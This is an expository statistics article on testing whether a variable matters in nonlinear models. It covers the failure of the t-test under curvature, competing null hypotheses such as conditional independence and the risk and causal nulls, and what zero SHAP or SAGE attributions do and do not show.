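# Hypothesis tests for variable importance in nonlinear models

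## The test of a zero coefficient in linear regression

A hypothesis test for variable importance is a statistical procedure for deciding whether one input, such as the age of a house, matters to an outcome, such as its sale price, given the other inputs. Since the early twentieth century, statisticians have mostly run such tests in linear regression, where each variable has a coefficient and a variable that does not matter has a coefficient of zero. Random forests (averages over many decision trees) and neural networks often predict better than linear regression. But as Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) point out in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, a variable's role in a black-box model is spread over the whole model, and no single parameter measures it. Testing a variable in such a model therefore requires rebuilding the classical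 test, the t-test of a zero coefficient, piece by piece.

### The t-test

A linear regression describes an outcome Y as a weighted sum of variables plus noise:

Y = β_0 + β_1 X_1 + … + β_k X_k + ε

The coefficient β_j is the change in the expected value of Y when X_j rises by one unit and all the other variables, X_-j, stay fixed. Since β_j is unknown, the analyst estimates the coefficients from n observations by least squares, choosing the values b_0, …, b_k that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Even if β_j is exactly zero, noise in the sample almost always makes b_j nonzero. The analyst therefore needs to judge whether noise alone could easily have produced an estimate as far from zero as b_j.

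The null hypothesis is the precise statement that the variable does not matter, here β_j = 0. A test statistic is a number, computed from the data, that tends to land far from zero when the null hypothesis is false. For a regression coefficient it is the t statistic,

t_j = b_j / se_j

where se_j, the standard error, estimates how much b_j would vary from one sample to the next. Its square is s² divided by the sum of squares of whatever part of X_j the other variables do not explain linearly. Here s² is the sum of squared residuals (the errors of the fitted regression) divided by n − p, and p counts the coefficients, intercept included.

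The null distribution is the distribution of the statistic across samples when the null hypothesis is true. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, derives it from the normal linear model, which assumes that the expected value of Y is linear in the variables and that the errors are independent and normal with common variance σ². Under those assumptions, b_j is normal with mean β_j. The estimate s² is independent of b_j, and s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − p degrees of freedom, divided by n − p. The unknown σ cancels in (b_j − β_j)/se_j, which follows the t distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. That distribution depends only on n and p, so the analyst can look it up without knowing the true coefficients. For large n − p it is close to the standard normal distribution, which has 5% of its mass beyond ±1.96.

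The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Ding analyses data from an experiment that randomly assigned people to a job training programme. He regresses their 1978 earnings on programme membership and ten background variables, which leaves 433 degrees of freedom. The coefficient of the programme is about 1,671 dollars with a standard error of 641, so t is 2.61 and the p-value is 0.0095. The coefficient of age has a t of 1.17 and a p-value of 0.24.

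The analyst fixes a significance level in advance, usually 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. This level is the highest probability of a false rejection that the test should allow. At 5%, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis for the programme but not for age. Failing to reject is weak evidence that a variable is useless. None of the ten background variables has a p-value below 5% by itself, but a joint test of all ten gives a p-value of 0.049.

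A good test needs both validity and power. A test is valid if its false rejection rate is at most its level under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. Its power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. A test that never rejects, for example, is valid but has no power.

For any one distribution with finite variance, the t-test's false rejection rate approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. But at any sample size, however large, the rate is close to 100% for some distribution in this class. Romano proved this in 2004, and Lundborg, Kim and colleagues (2024) recall the result in *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing*. The t-test avoids this problem under the normal linear model only because the model excludes such distributions.

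To check how much the test depends on the assumptions of the normal linear model, Ding simulated 5,000 data sets under each of several kinds of error. Replacing normal errors with strongly skewed exponential ones did the test little harm, since b_j is a kind of average and averages tend towards normality. Errors whose variance changed with the variable did more harm, because the usual standard error then came out too small. The remedy is the robust or "sandwich" standard error, due to Eicker, Huber and White. The usual formula pools all the squared residuals into one s². The robust formula multiplies each squared residual by the squared value of the adjusted X_j for the same observation, so large errors add more to the standard error where they have more effect on b_j.

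### One zero, several readings

When the linear model is correct and the noise is normal, with constant variance and independent of the variables, β_j = 0 implies much more than that one coefficient is zero.

Most directly, a zero coefficient β_j means that changing X_j while holding X_-j fixed does not change the expected outcome. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) bases its test on the average squared derivative of the regression function with respect to X_j, which in a linear model equals β_j² up to a constant.

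The estimate b_j is zero exactly when the partial correlation of Y and X_j is zero. This partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals from regressing Y on X_-j and the residuals from regressing X_j on X_-j. Multiplying it by the ratio of the two residual standard deviations gives b_j.

Prediction error gives another reading. Split X_j into the part that a linear regression on X_-j explains and a remainder R_j. If the analyst drops X_j, the other coefficients adjust and absorb the explained part. What they cannot absorb is β_j R_j, which joins the noise. The error variance therefore rises from σ² to

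σ² + β_j² × Var(R_j)

and the rise is zero only if β_j is zero, provided that the other variables do not determine X_j completely. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) uses this expression for normally distributed variables, where no predictor of any shape can do better without X_j than the linear one does.

The link to the t-test is exact. Ding proves that testing a zero coefficient and testing the rise in squared error are the same test. For a single variable,

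t_j² = (RSS without X_j − RSS with X_j) / s²

where RSS is the residual sum of squares. This is arithmetic and holds in every data set, whether or not the linear model is true. In large samples it puts t_j near the square root of n times the rise in error, divided by σ. Bladen and colleagues reach the same relation for equally correlated variables, partly by way of a conjecture about how the remaining coefficients absorb the missing one, but the identity makes both the restriction and the conjecture unnecessary.

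The formula also shows how correlation between variables reduces power. Suppose Y = 0.2 X1 plus standard normal noise, with X1 standard normal and 100 observations. A regression on X1 alone gives a t statistic centred near 2, and the test rejects in about half of all samples. Suppose we then add a second variable X2 that has a correlation of 0.9 with X1 and no effect of its own. Only 19% of the variance of X1 is left unexplained by X2, so the centre of the t statistic falls to about 0.87 and power drops to about 14%. Recovering the lost power would take more than five times as many observations. The test should have low power here, because when X2 can stand in for X1, the data hold little information about whether X1 is needed.

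The last reading of β_j = 0 is conditional independence, meaning that the distribution of Y does not depend on X_j once X_-j is known. This follows from β_j = 0 in this model because Y is normal, with a mean that depends on X_j only through β_j X_j and a variance that does not depend on the variables. Lundborg and colleagues distinguish conditional independence from conditional mean independence, the weaker condition that X_j does not change the expected value of Y once X_-j is known. In the linear model with normal noise the two conditions are equivalent, and a single t-test covers every reading.

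### A variable that matters and has a zero coefficient

None of these equivalences is safe once the regression function curves. A small example is enough to pull them apart. Let X1 and X2 be standard normal variables with correlation 0.9, and let

Y = X1² + ε

with ε standard normal and independent of both. X1 matters a great deal, since X1² accounts for two thirds of the variance of Y. X2 adds nothing once X1 is known. Lundborg and colleagues use nearly the same case, with an unrelated second variable, to show that a variable can be clearly important for prediction and still have zero covariance with the outcome.

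Suppose an analyst regresses Y on X1 alone. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) defines the coefficient, even when no line is correct, as the slope of the line that minimises the expected squared error in the population. For X1 that slope is the covariance of X1 and Y divided by the variance of X1. The covariance is E[X1³], which is zero because the normal distribution is symmetric. The best line is therefore flat, at height 1, and the null hypothesis β_1 = 0 is true.

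One might expect the t-test to reject this true hypothesis 5% of the time. It does so about 31% of the time, and the calculation is short. Around the best line the residual is

δ = X1² − 1 + ε

Its variance is 2 from the curve plus 1 from the noise, which makes 3. Since X1 has variance 1, the classical formula takes the large-sample variance of √n b_1 to be 3 as well. The true variance is E[δ² X1²]. The second, fourth and sixth moments of a standard normal variable are 1, 3 and 15, so

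E[(X1² − 1)² X1²] = 15 − 2×3 + 1 = 10

and the noise adds 1, for a total of 11. The ratio of true to assumed variance is 11/3, about 3.67, which is the quantity that Buja and colleagues use to compare the two kinds of standard error. The t statistic therefore has a standard deviation of √(11/3), about 1.91, where the test assumes 1. It passes ±1.96 whenever a standard normal variable passes ±1.02, and that happens with probability 0.31.

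More data do not help, because both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n. Their ratio stays at 11/3, and the rejection rate approaches 31%. The classical standard error is too small because the curve is furthest from the flat line at extreme values of X1, where observations influence the slope most.

A robust standard error estimates the right variance. Buja and colleagues stress that it remains correct in large samples when the regression function is nonlinear, as well as when the error variance is uneven, its best-known use. The robust t statistic is standard normal in the limit, so the test rejects in about 5% of large samples. This relies on X1 being a random draw, as it is here. For variables whose values the experimenter fixes in advance, *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) notes that robust standard errors are conservative, meaning they tend to be too large.

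The robust test is valid for the hypothesis that the best line is flat, but it is useless for testing whether X1 matters, because its power equals its level at every large sample size. The classical test's higher rejection rate of 31% comes entirely from a wrong standard error and does not increase with the sample size.

With X2 added to the regression, both best linear coefficients are still zero. The same calculation, applied to the part of each variable that the other does not explain, gives a ratio of about 1.51 for X1 and exactly 1 for X2. The classical test then rejects for X1 in about 11% of large samples and for X2 in 5%. Robust tests reject for each in 5%, so they cannot distinguish X1, which generates the signal, from X2, which is redundant. Dropping X1 does not increase the expected error of the linear regression, but it raises the mean squared error of the best possible predictor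 from 1 to about 1.69.

Distortions of this size also occur in real data. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six variables. The share of industrial property had a t statistic of 2.82 with the classical standard error and 1.53 with the robust one, and they estimated its variance ratio at 3.3, close to the 3.67 above. The error can also go in the other direction, as it did for median income, where the classical t was −0.98 and the robust t was −1.70. In principle, the variance ratio can take any value from zero to infinity.

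Little of this is visible in regression output. Ding reproduces Anscombe's quartet, four data sets from 1973 with eleven points each. All four have a fitted slope of 0.50, a t statistic of about 4.24 and a p-value of 0.002. One is a noisy line and another is a smooth curve. In the third, a single outlier changes the slope, and in the fourth, all but one of the points share the same x value.

The statistician David Freedman argued in 2006 that a correct standard error is of little use if the quantity it belongs to has no meaning, and *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* repeats this objection. Buja and colleagues answer that the slope is still meaningful as a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of observations, with the most weight on pairs far apart in X_j. In the example, ignoring noise, the line through two observations at x and x′ has slope x + x′, so pairs on the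 right slope upwards, pairs on the left slope downwards, and the average is zero. Zero is a fair description of the parabola's average slope, but it doesn't show whether X1 matters. Buja and colleagues themselves name the symmetric parabola as a case with no single direction of association.

The average also depends on who is in the sample. If X1 had mean 1 instead of 0 and the same relation to Y, the best linear coefficient would be 2. Two studies of the same mechanism could report coefficients of 0 and 2, each correct for its own population.

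An analyst who knew that the relation was quadratic could add X1² as another column. With 100 observations its t statistic would be around 14, and the t-test would work as intended. But analysts often don't know the form of the relation. With many variables and possible interactions, the list of candidate terms grows quickly, and Buja and colleagues warn that choosing terms by looking at the data invalidates the classical p-values. The t-test also missed nonlinear effects in simulations by Horel and Giesecke in 2019, where it detected the one linear variable every time but each of six nonlinear ones only 5% to 10% of the time. Testing with a forest or a network is attractive because these models can learn nonlinear shapes without a list of candidate terms.

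### What a nonlinear test must supply

Linear regression supplies a null hypothesis and a test statistic together, but a test for nonlinear models needs a null hypothesis that does not mention a coefficient. The interpretations above are the natural candidates, and the analyst has to choose among them because a variable can satisfy one and violate another. The test also needs a statistic that can be computed from any fitted model and that moves away from its null value when the variable matters, even if the response rises over part of the variable's range and falls over the rest.

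A test for a nonlinear model also needs a null distribution, which is usually the hardest part. The t distribution came from a theorem that assumes the line is correct and the errors are normal. We have no such theorem for a fitted forest, and getting the statistic's spread wrong is enough to make a test unreliable. In the example, the spread was off by a factor of 1.9, which alone raised the error rate from 5% to 31%.

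## Null hypotheses that can replace a zero coefficient

When the regression function is nonlinear, the interpretations of a zero coefficient are no longer all equivalent, and each becomes a candidate null hypothesis. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) compare these candidates in *Null importance* and work out when two of them are equivalent.

### Six candidate hypotheses

Under conditional independence, the distribution of Y does not depend on X_j once one knows the other variables:

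P(Y | X_j, X_-j) = P(Y | X_-j)

This hypothesis suits a researcher who wants to find every variable that adds information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) adopt it in *Panning for Gold* with genetic studies in mind, where a disease may depend on a few of the thousands or millions of measured variants. They look for the smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant, called the Markov blanket of Y. Under mild conditions, this set is unique and consists of the variables for which conditional independence is false.

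Conditional mean independence restricts the same idea to the expected value of Y:

E[Y | X_j, X_-j] = E[Y | X_-j]

Lundborg and colleagues measure departures from it by

τ = E[(E[Y | X_j, X_-j] − E[Y | X_-j])²]

which is zero exactly when the hypothesis is true. τ is also the amount by which the mean squared error of the best predictor rises when X_j is missing, so the hypothesis fits the question of whether X_j helps to predict Y in squared error. For X1 in the running example, Y = X1² + ε, τ is about 0.69. *A general nonparametric framework for testing hypotheses about function-valued parameters* (2026) presents conditional mean independence as the model-free counterpart of the F-test, the joint version of the t-test. It describes methods for testing the hypothesis as an active area of research, particularly when there are many variables.

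The risk null extends this reading to other ways of scoring a prediction. The risk of a prediction function is its expected loss, and the loss may be squared error or anything else. Let R* be the lowest risk that any function in some class can achieve, and let R*_-j be the lowest risk among the functions in that class that ignore x_j. The risk null is

R*_-j = R*

A clinic deciding whether to keep paying for a laboratory measurement needs to know whether its predictions would be less accurate without it. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the importance of a variable as the accuracy that the best possible predictor loses without it. The analyst can choose how to measure accuracy, for instance by R² (the share of the variance of Y that the predictor explains) or by the share of cases classified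 correctly. They place essentially no restrictions on the predictor's form, so the result describes the population rather than one algorithm. Measured by R², the importance of X1 in the example is 0.23, because R² falls from 0.67 to 0.44 without it.

The functional null concerns a function, with no reference to a distribution. It holds if some function g of the other variables satisfies

f(x_j, x_-j) = g(x_-j) for all x

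Raskutti and colleagues distinguish this global version from a local one, in which f does not depend on x_j near a particular point, and a pointwise one, in which the derivative of f with respect to x_j is zero at that point. For a smooth function, the global version implies the local one, and the local one implies the pointwise one. The reverse implications are false. For example, x² has a zero derivative at 0 but is not constant on any interval around 0. The functional null is the right hypothesis for finding out whether a formula uses a variable. The formula can be the true regression function, which gives the expected value of Y for each x, or a fitted model.

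Marginal independence leaves the other variables out altogether:

P(Y | X_j) = P(Y)

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers to show how the choice of null hypothesis depends on the question. To find out which biomarkers are associated with the disease, the doctor tests marginal independence. To find out whether the best prediction requires a particular biomarker, the doctor tests whether that biomarker and the disease are independent given all the others. To find out whether a cheap panel could replace the biomarker, the doctor conditions on that panel alone.

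The causal null concerns what would happen if somebody changed X_j:

P(Y | do(X_j = x)) = P(Y | do(X_j = x′)) for all x and x′

Here do(X_j = x) means someone sets X_j to x, rather than observing that value. This is the hypothesis to test when deciding whether to intervene. *Causal null hypotheses of sustained treatment strategies* defines a stricter version, the sharp causal null, under which the treatment changes no individual's outcome. The difference matters if a treatment helps some people as much as it harms others. Suppose a person whose outcome would be u without treatment gets −u with it, and u is distributed symmetrically around zero. The treatment then changes almost everyone's outcome but leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged.

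In the running example, the hypotheses give different verdicts on the same two variables:

| Null hypothesis | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero linear coefficient | true | true |
| Marginal independence | false | false |
| Conditional independence | false | true |
| Conditional mean independence | false | true |
| Risk null (squared error, any function) | false | true |
| Functional null (true regression function) | false | true |
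| Causal null | false, if X1 produces Y | depends on what produces X1 |

Marginal independence is false for X2 because when X2 is far from zero, X1 usually is too. X2 alone explains about 44% of the variance of Y. The causal entry for X2 is open because two mechanisms with different causal effects produce the same joint distribution. If X1 influences X2, setting X2 by hand does not change Y. If X2 influences X1, so that X1 = 0.9 X2 plus noise, raising X2 from 0 to 2 raises the expected value of Y from 0.19 to 3.43.

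### Means, distributions and losses

Conditional independence implies conditional mean independence, because two identical distributions have the same mean. A valid test of conditional mean independence is therefore also a valid test of conditional independence, as Lundborg and colleagues point out. For a binary outcome the two hypotheses are equivalent, because the mean is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution.

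For other outcomes they can differ. Raskutti and colleagues include a variable that changes only the variance of Y, and a simple version is

Y = X1 + exp(X2/2) × ε

where X1, X2 and ε are independent standard normal variables. The expected value of Y is X1 whatever X2 is, so X2 satisfies conditional mean independence, and the best predictor in squared error ignores it. Conditional independence is false, because the standard deviation of Y grows from 0.37 when X2 is −2 to 2.72 when X2 is 2. An investor deciding how much to hold in reserve would care about X2 a good deal.

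Lundborg and colleagues prefer to test conditional mean independence, partly because rejecting it means that X_j improves prediction, whereas rejecting conditional independence does not immediately imply this in general. That difference applies to a predictor that outputs a single number and is scored by squared error. For predictors that output a whole distribution, Raskutti and colleagues show that the risk null and conditional independence are equivalent if the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule and the class of predictors is rich enough. Rejecting conditional independence then also means that X_j improves prediction. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss for predicted distributions whose expected value is lowest only for the true distribution. The usual example is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the outcome that occurred.

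Dai, Shen and Pan (2021), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, prove that if Y is conditionally independent of X_j, the best achievable risk is the same with and without X_j for every loss. The converse holds for cross-entropy but not for losses in general, and they warn that a conclusion about a variable applies only to the loss used to reach it. For example, a variable can have a strong effect without changing the best classification error. Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.6 without a marker and 0.9 with it, and half of all patients have the marker. The best prediction is recovery in both groups, so the best classifier is right 75% of the time whether or not it uses the marker. The marker therefore satisfies the risk null under classification error, but not under cross-entropy, where knowing the marker lowers the best expected loss from 0.56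 to 0.50.

Whether the risk null holds depends on the class of functions as well as the loss. Raskutti and colleagues take X1 uniform between −1 and 1, set X2 = X1², and let Y equal X2. X1 determines Y, so X2 is conditionally independent of Y given X1. If the prediction function must be linear, f(x1, x2) = x2 makes no error when both variables are available. Without X2, the best linear function of X1 is the constant 1/3, and the mean squared error rises to 4/45, the entire variance of Y. The risk null is therefore false for X2, even though the conditional independence null is true.

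Restricting the class to linear functions can also make an important variable satisfy the risk null, as X1 does in the running example even though it produces the signal. The null hypothesis of the t-test is itself a risk null, with squared error as the loss and linear functions as the class. For the risk null to match conditional independence, the class must contain the true conditional distribution of Y and, whenever X_j is redundant, a version of that distribution that does not use X_j. Forests and neural networks are attractive because they come closer to such a class than a linear model does.

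### Duplicated variables

If f is the true regression function, the functional null is nearly equivalent to conditional mean independence, because both mean that the expected outcome can be written without x_j. They differ only at combinations of predictor values that never occur in the population, where the data don't constrain f.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) extends the link to conditional independence. If no variable is an exact function of the others, the two hypotheses are equivalent when Y is the regression function plus noise independent of all the variables. They are also equivalent for a binary outcome when the probability of a 1 is a one-to-one transformation of the function, as in logistic regression. Raskutti and colleagues prove an equivalence for the narrower case of outcomes without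 noise. The equivalence fails when the noise depends on X_j, as with the variable that affects only the variance.

Any test of conditional mean independence, such as the one by Lundborg and colleagues, also tests the functional null for the true regression function. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no test designed for the functional null and give this as a reason to work with conditional independence, but that objection seems too strong.

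The assumption that no variable is a function of the others is doing real work. Raskutti and colleagues let X2 be an exact copy of X1 and set

Y = ½ X1 + ½ X2

X1 adds no information about Y once X2 is known, and vice versa. The conditional independence null is therefore true for each variable, though together they determine Y completely. An analyst who tested the variables one by one and dropped both would have nothing left to predict with. The functional null also has a problem, because whether it is true for X1 depends on which formula we use. The formula above uses both variables, since changing (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the result from 0 to 1. But Y = X2 is equally correct and doesn't use X1. The two formulas disagree only where x1 and x2 differ, and no observation will ever fall there.

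The Markov blanket is also no longer unique in this case, since either X1 or X2 alone would serve. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest removing repeated variables, or keeping one representative of each group, before the analysis. The alternative is to test the group as a whole. Every hypothesis in this section still makes sense when a set of variables replaces X_j. Dai and colleagues designed their tests for sets because a single pixel in an image is almost never needed, while a region may be.

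Near-exact copies cause a related difficulty. Let X2 = X1 + 0.1 η, with η standard normal noise, and add standard normal noise to Y. Conditional independence is now false for both variables, because each contains a little information that the other lacks. But removing one of them raises the mean squared error by only about 0.0025, and even the t-test, which has the right model here, would need about 1,500 observations to have a 50% chance of rejecting. Any noise in the copy makes the null hypothesis false, but an analyst could not see the effect of noise this small in a moderate sample.

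### One variable on its own

Marginal independence is much easier to work with than conditional independence. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for variable importance, calls estimating what a variable adds to all the others substantially harder. Candès and colleagues explain that researchers who cannot compute p-values for conditional independence often use marginal ones instead, but that these are not valid in general for the conditional hypothesis. In the running example, a good marginal test with enough data will reject for X2 almost every time, though X2 is useless once X1 is available.

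A marginal test can also miss a variable that matters. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Given X1 alone, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because X2 is equally likely to match X1 or differ from it. The same holds for X2, so each variable is marginally independent of Y. A researcher who screened the variables one at a time would discard both, even though learning X1 when X2 is already known raises the best possible accuracy from 50% to 100%.

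Raskutti and colleagues state that if X_j is independent of the other variables, conditional independence implies marginal independence. This holds because the distribution of Y given X_j is an average, over the other variables, of the distribution of Y given all the variables, and neither that distribution nor the weights depend on X_j. The converse requires a further assumption that rules out interactions. Candès and colleagues remark in passing that the two hypotheses coincide for independent variables. This is true when the effects of the variables are additive, but exclusive-or is a counterexample to the general claim.

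### Intervening on a variable

Connecting any of these statistical hypotheses to the causal null requires an assumption about how X_j got its values, and the cleanest is randomisation. Raskutti and colleagues show that marginal independence and the causal null coincide if X_j is independent of the outcomes each person would have under each value of X_j, the observed outcome is the one for the value the person received, and every value being compared has some chance of occurring. The distribution of Y among people with X_j = x is then the distribution that would result from setting X_j to x for everyone. In the job training experiment that Ding analysed, who joined was decided at random, so a dependence between joining and later earnings can only be an effect of the programme.

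Without randomisation, a hidden common cause can make the marginal, conditional and risk nulls false even when the causal null is true. Suppose an unmeasured variable Z raises both X_j and Y, and X_j has no effect on Y. X_j then predicts Y, and still does after the analyst adjusts for the other measured variables, because Z is not among them.

The causal null can also be false when conditional independence is true. In a chain X → M → Y, where X affects Y only through the mediator M, changing X changes Y, but X adds no information about Y once M is known. X2 in the running example is such a case if it influences X1. A clinical trial analyst who controlled for blood pressure could therefore wrongly conclude that a blood pressure drug has no effect on strokes.

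Conditioning on the mediator can also be appropriate. Raskutti and colleagues discuss experiments in which biologists silence one gene and record the activity of all the others. Silencing gene g may alter the activity of gene j only through intermediate genes. This is a real effect of g, so a test of the total effect should detect it. They argue that a drug developer has more use for a hypothesis about the direct effect, which is the effect of g on j with the intermediate genes held constant, and is zero in this case.

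Conditional mean independence also has a causal interpretation under stronger assumptions. The treatment must be binary, and the other variables must include every factor, measured before treatment, that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Lundborg and colleagues note that the hypothesis is then false exactly when the treatment has a nonzero average effect in some subgroup. For example, a treatment that helps the young and harms the old equally could have an average effect of zero across the whole population and still violate the hypothesis.

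### The population and the fitted model

A hypothesis about a variable can concern the population, meaning the unknown distribution that generated the data, or one model fitted to a sample. The functional null for a fitted model is hardly a statistical hypothesis, because anyone with access to the model can change x_j and see whether the output changes, without a p-value. A fitted model's expected error on new data, however, is unknown, and the analyst has to estimate it. Hypotheses about accuracy can also concern either a fitted model or the population. Dai and colleagues classify the original test based on LOCO (leave one covariate out, the rise in error after refitting without X_j) as a test about models fitted to a given data set. Their own test concerns the best possible predictors in the population.

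A model may use a variable that is irrelevant in the population. Ewald and colleagues take a standard normal X1, an exact copy X2, and an outcome Y that is independent of both. The model

f(x) = x1 − x2

always outputs 0, which is the best possible prediction, and has a mean squared error of 1. If one shuffles X1 across observations, the two terms no longer cancel and the error rises to 3. The rise, known as permutation importance, is 2, although X1 has nothing to do with Y.

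This also happens in fitted models. Ewald and colleagues also simulated 10,000 observations of five variables and trained a linear model with pairwise interactions on 70% of them. Two of the variables were near-copies of each other and unrelated to Y. The fitted model explained more than 99% of the variance in test data, yet it contained the term 0.36 x1 − 0.36 x2 for the two irrelevant variables. The model could rely on them and still be accurate because the term is almost zero on real observations. Random forests can also use irrelevant variables, because they usually consider only a random subset of the variables at each split to keep the trees diverse. When that subset contains X2 but not X1, the tree has to split on X2.

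The reverse case is just as common. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people in a US health survey. They used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as predictors and deliberately left out body mass index, so it is null for that model. In the population, body mass index is correlated with variables the model uses, such as waist circumference, so it still contains information about the predicted risk. The model's formula doesn't show whether body mass index adds anything to the other four variables in the population.

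A learning algorithm can leave out variables without anyone choosing to exclude them. The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, tends to keep only a few variables from a highly correlated group. Chen and colleagues applied it to real measurements of 1,000 genes, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A gene that the lasso drops from a correlated group is null for the fitted model, but it may be one of those 40. Williamson and colleagues make the more general point that a highly predictive variable can look unimportant because a particular algorithm hardly uses it.

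The appropriate null hypothesis depends on who is asking. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know which inputs affected the bank's decision. Changing an input that the bank's model ignores will not help, even if that input predicts default well. Audits for discrimination often examine the model's predictions too. Raskutti and colleagues observe that several definitions of fairness are null hypotheses with the model's prediction in place of Y. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be marginally independent of a protected attribute such as sex, and counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute would leave the distribution of predictions unchanged.

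A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in the particular model, since many models may fit about equally well. Reyero Lobo and colleagues recommend that such scientists state the hypothesis about the population and treat the fitted model as an imperfect estimate of the true regression function. Some researchers object that a refitted model is a different model, so LOCO describes the learning algorithm and should not be compared with methods that keep one model fixed. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that refitting affects the estimate, but they argue that both kinds of method can estimate the same population quantity. They think the fitted model's errors should be accounted for when estimating importance and calculating p-values, and that the null hypothesis should not refer to the model.

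## What a zero attribution does and does not show

People who fit a forest or a neural network often judge its variables by attributions, numbers meant to represent each variable's share of a prediction or of the model's accuracy. A variable with an attribution near zero appears to satisfy some null hypothesis, and scientists sometimes use this to narrow down their variables. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) list examples from several fields in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. One team studying wastewater treatment used average attributions to pick 4 of 32 variables for a closer look, and another, studying physiological ageing, picked 20 of 48. What an analyst can conclude from a zero depends on which attribution they computed, and several have nearly the same name.

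### Shapley values and value functions

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a value function v(S), the amount that a subset S of the p players would win without the rest. The Shapley value of player j is

φ_j = Σ_S [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / (p × C(p − 1, |S|))

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out j, |S| is the number of players in S, and C(p − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of that size. Put another way, the players join one at a time in random order, and φ_j is the average amount by which the total changes when j joins. With two players,

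φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a game's value among its players that has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the value of the full team minus the value of the empty one. Two players who add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them get the same share. A player who adds nothing to any subset gets zero. If two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

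For a model, the variables are the players, and the analyst has to decide what the model predicts when only the variables in S are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to a single prediction f(x). Their definition averages the model's predictions over the observations that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

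This version is conditional SHAP. The conditional distribution is hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee approximated it by assuming that the variables are independent. That amounts to fixing the known values and drawing the missing ones from their overall distribution, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_-S)]

Here X_-S stands for the variables outside S. Researchers now treat this second formula as a separate definition, interventional SHAP. Under either definition, the attributions at x add up to f(x) minus the average prediction. Researchers disagree on which version is the norm. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the interventional version as more widely used. Anyone reading a SHAP plot has to find out which version the software computed.

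SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed, applies Shapley values to a model's accuracy over the whole population. Its value function is the drop in expected loss, compared with always predicting the average, when the model knows the variables in S:

v(S) = E[ℓ(E[f(X)], Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)]

where ℓ is the loss and f_S is the conditional average from conditional SHAP. If the loss is squared error and f is the true regression function, v(S) is the variance of Y that the variables in S explain.

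Integrated gradients do without a value function. The analyst picks a baseline input x′ and adds up the derivative of f along the straight line from x′ to x:

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The method needs derivatives, so it suits neural networks but not forests, whose predictions change in jumps.

### The linear model

Let f(x) = β_0 + β_1 x_1 + … + β_p x_p. Under interventional SHAP, when x_j joins a subset, β_j x_j replaces β_j E[X_j] in the average prediction and nothing else changes. The difference is the same for every subset, so

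φ_j(x) = β_j (x_j − E[X_j])

Lundberg and Lee give this formula for independent variables, but under the interventional definition it also holds for dependent ones. Integrated gradients give β_j (x_j − x′_j), which is the same value when the baseline x′ is the mean.

In a linear model, a zero attribution at one observation does not show that β_j is zero, because φ_j is zero wherever x_j equals its mean. But if X_j varies at all, φ_j is zero at every observation exactly when β_j is zero. The hypothesis that the attribution is zero everywhere therefore generalises the classical null hypothesis β_j = 0 to any function f. The mean of φ_j² is β_j² Var(X_j), which is half the permutation importance that Bladen and colleagues derive for linear regression.

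In a linear model, a variable with a zero coefficient can have a nonzero conditional SHAP value. For example, if f(x) = x1, and X1 and X2 are standard normal with correlation 0.9, the coefficient of x2 is zero but its conditional SHAP value is 0.45 x2.

In the running example the regression function is f(x) = x1², and the interventional values are

φ_1 = x1² − 1 and φ_2 = 0

This attribution captures the effect of X1, which the best linear coefficient missed completely. It is still zero at x1 = 1 and x1 = −1, and its population average is zero because E[X1²] = 1. Analysts therefore average the absolute values, which gives about 0.97 for X1 and 0 for X2.

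### Zero on all the data

If f ignores x_j, interventional SHAP is zero for x_j at every point, because every difference in the formula is zero. The converse is false, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues show with a two-variable counterexample in which all observations lie on a ring in the plane. The interventional SHAP value of the first variable is zero at every point of the ring, yet the function changes with that variable on the ring itself.

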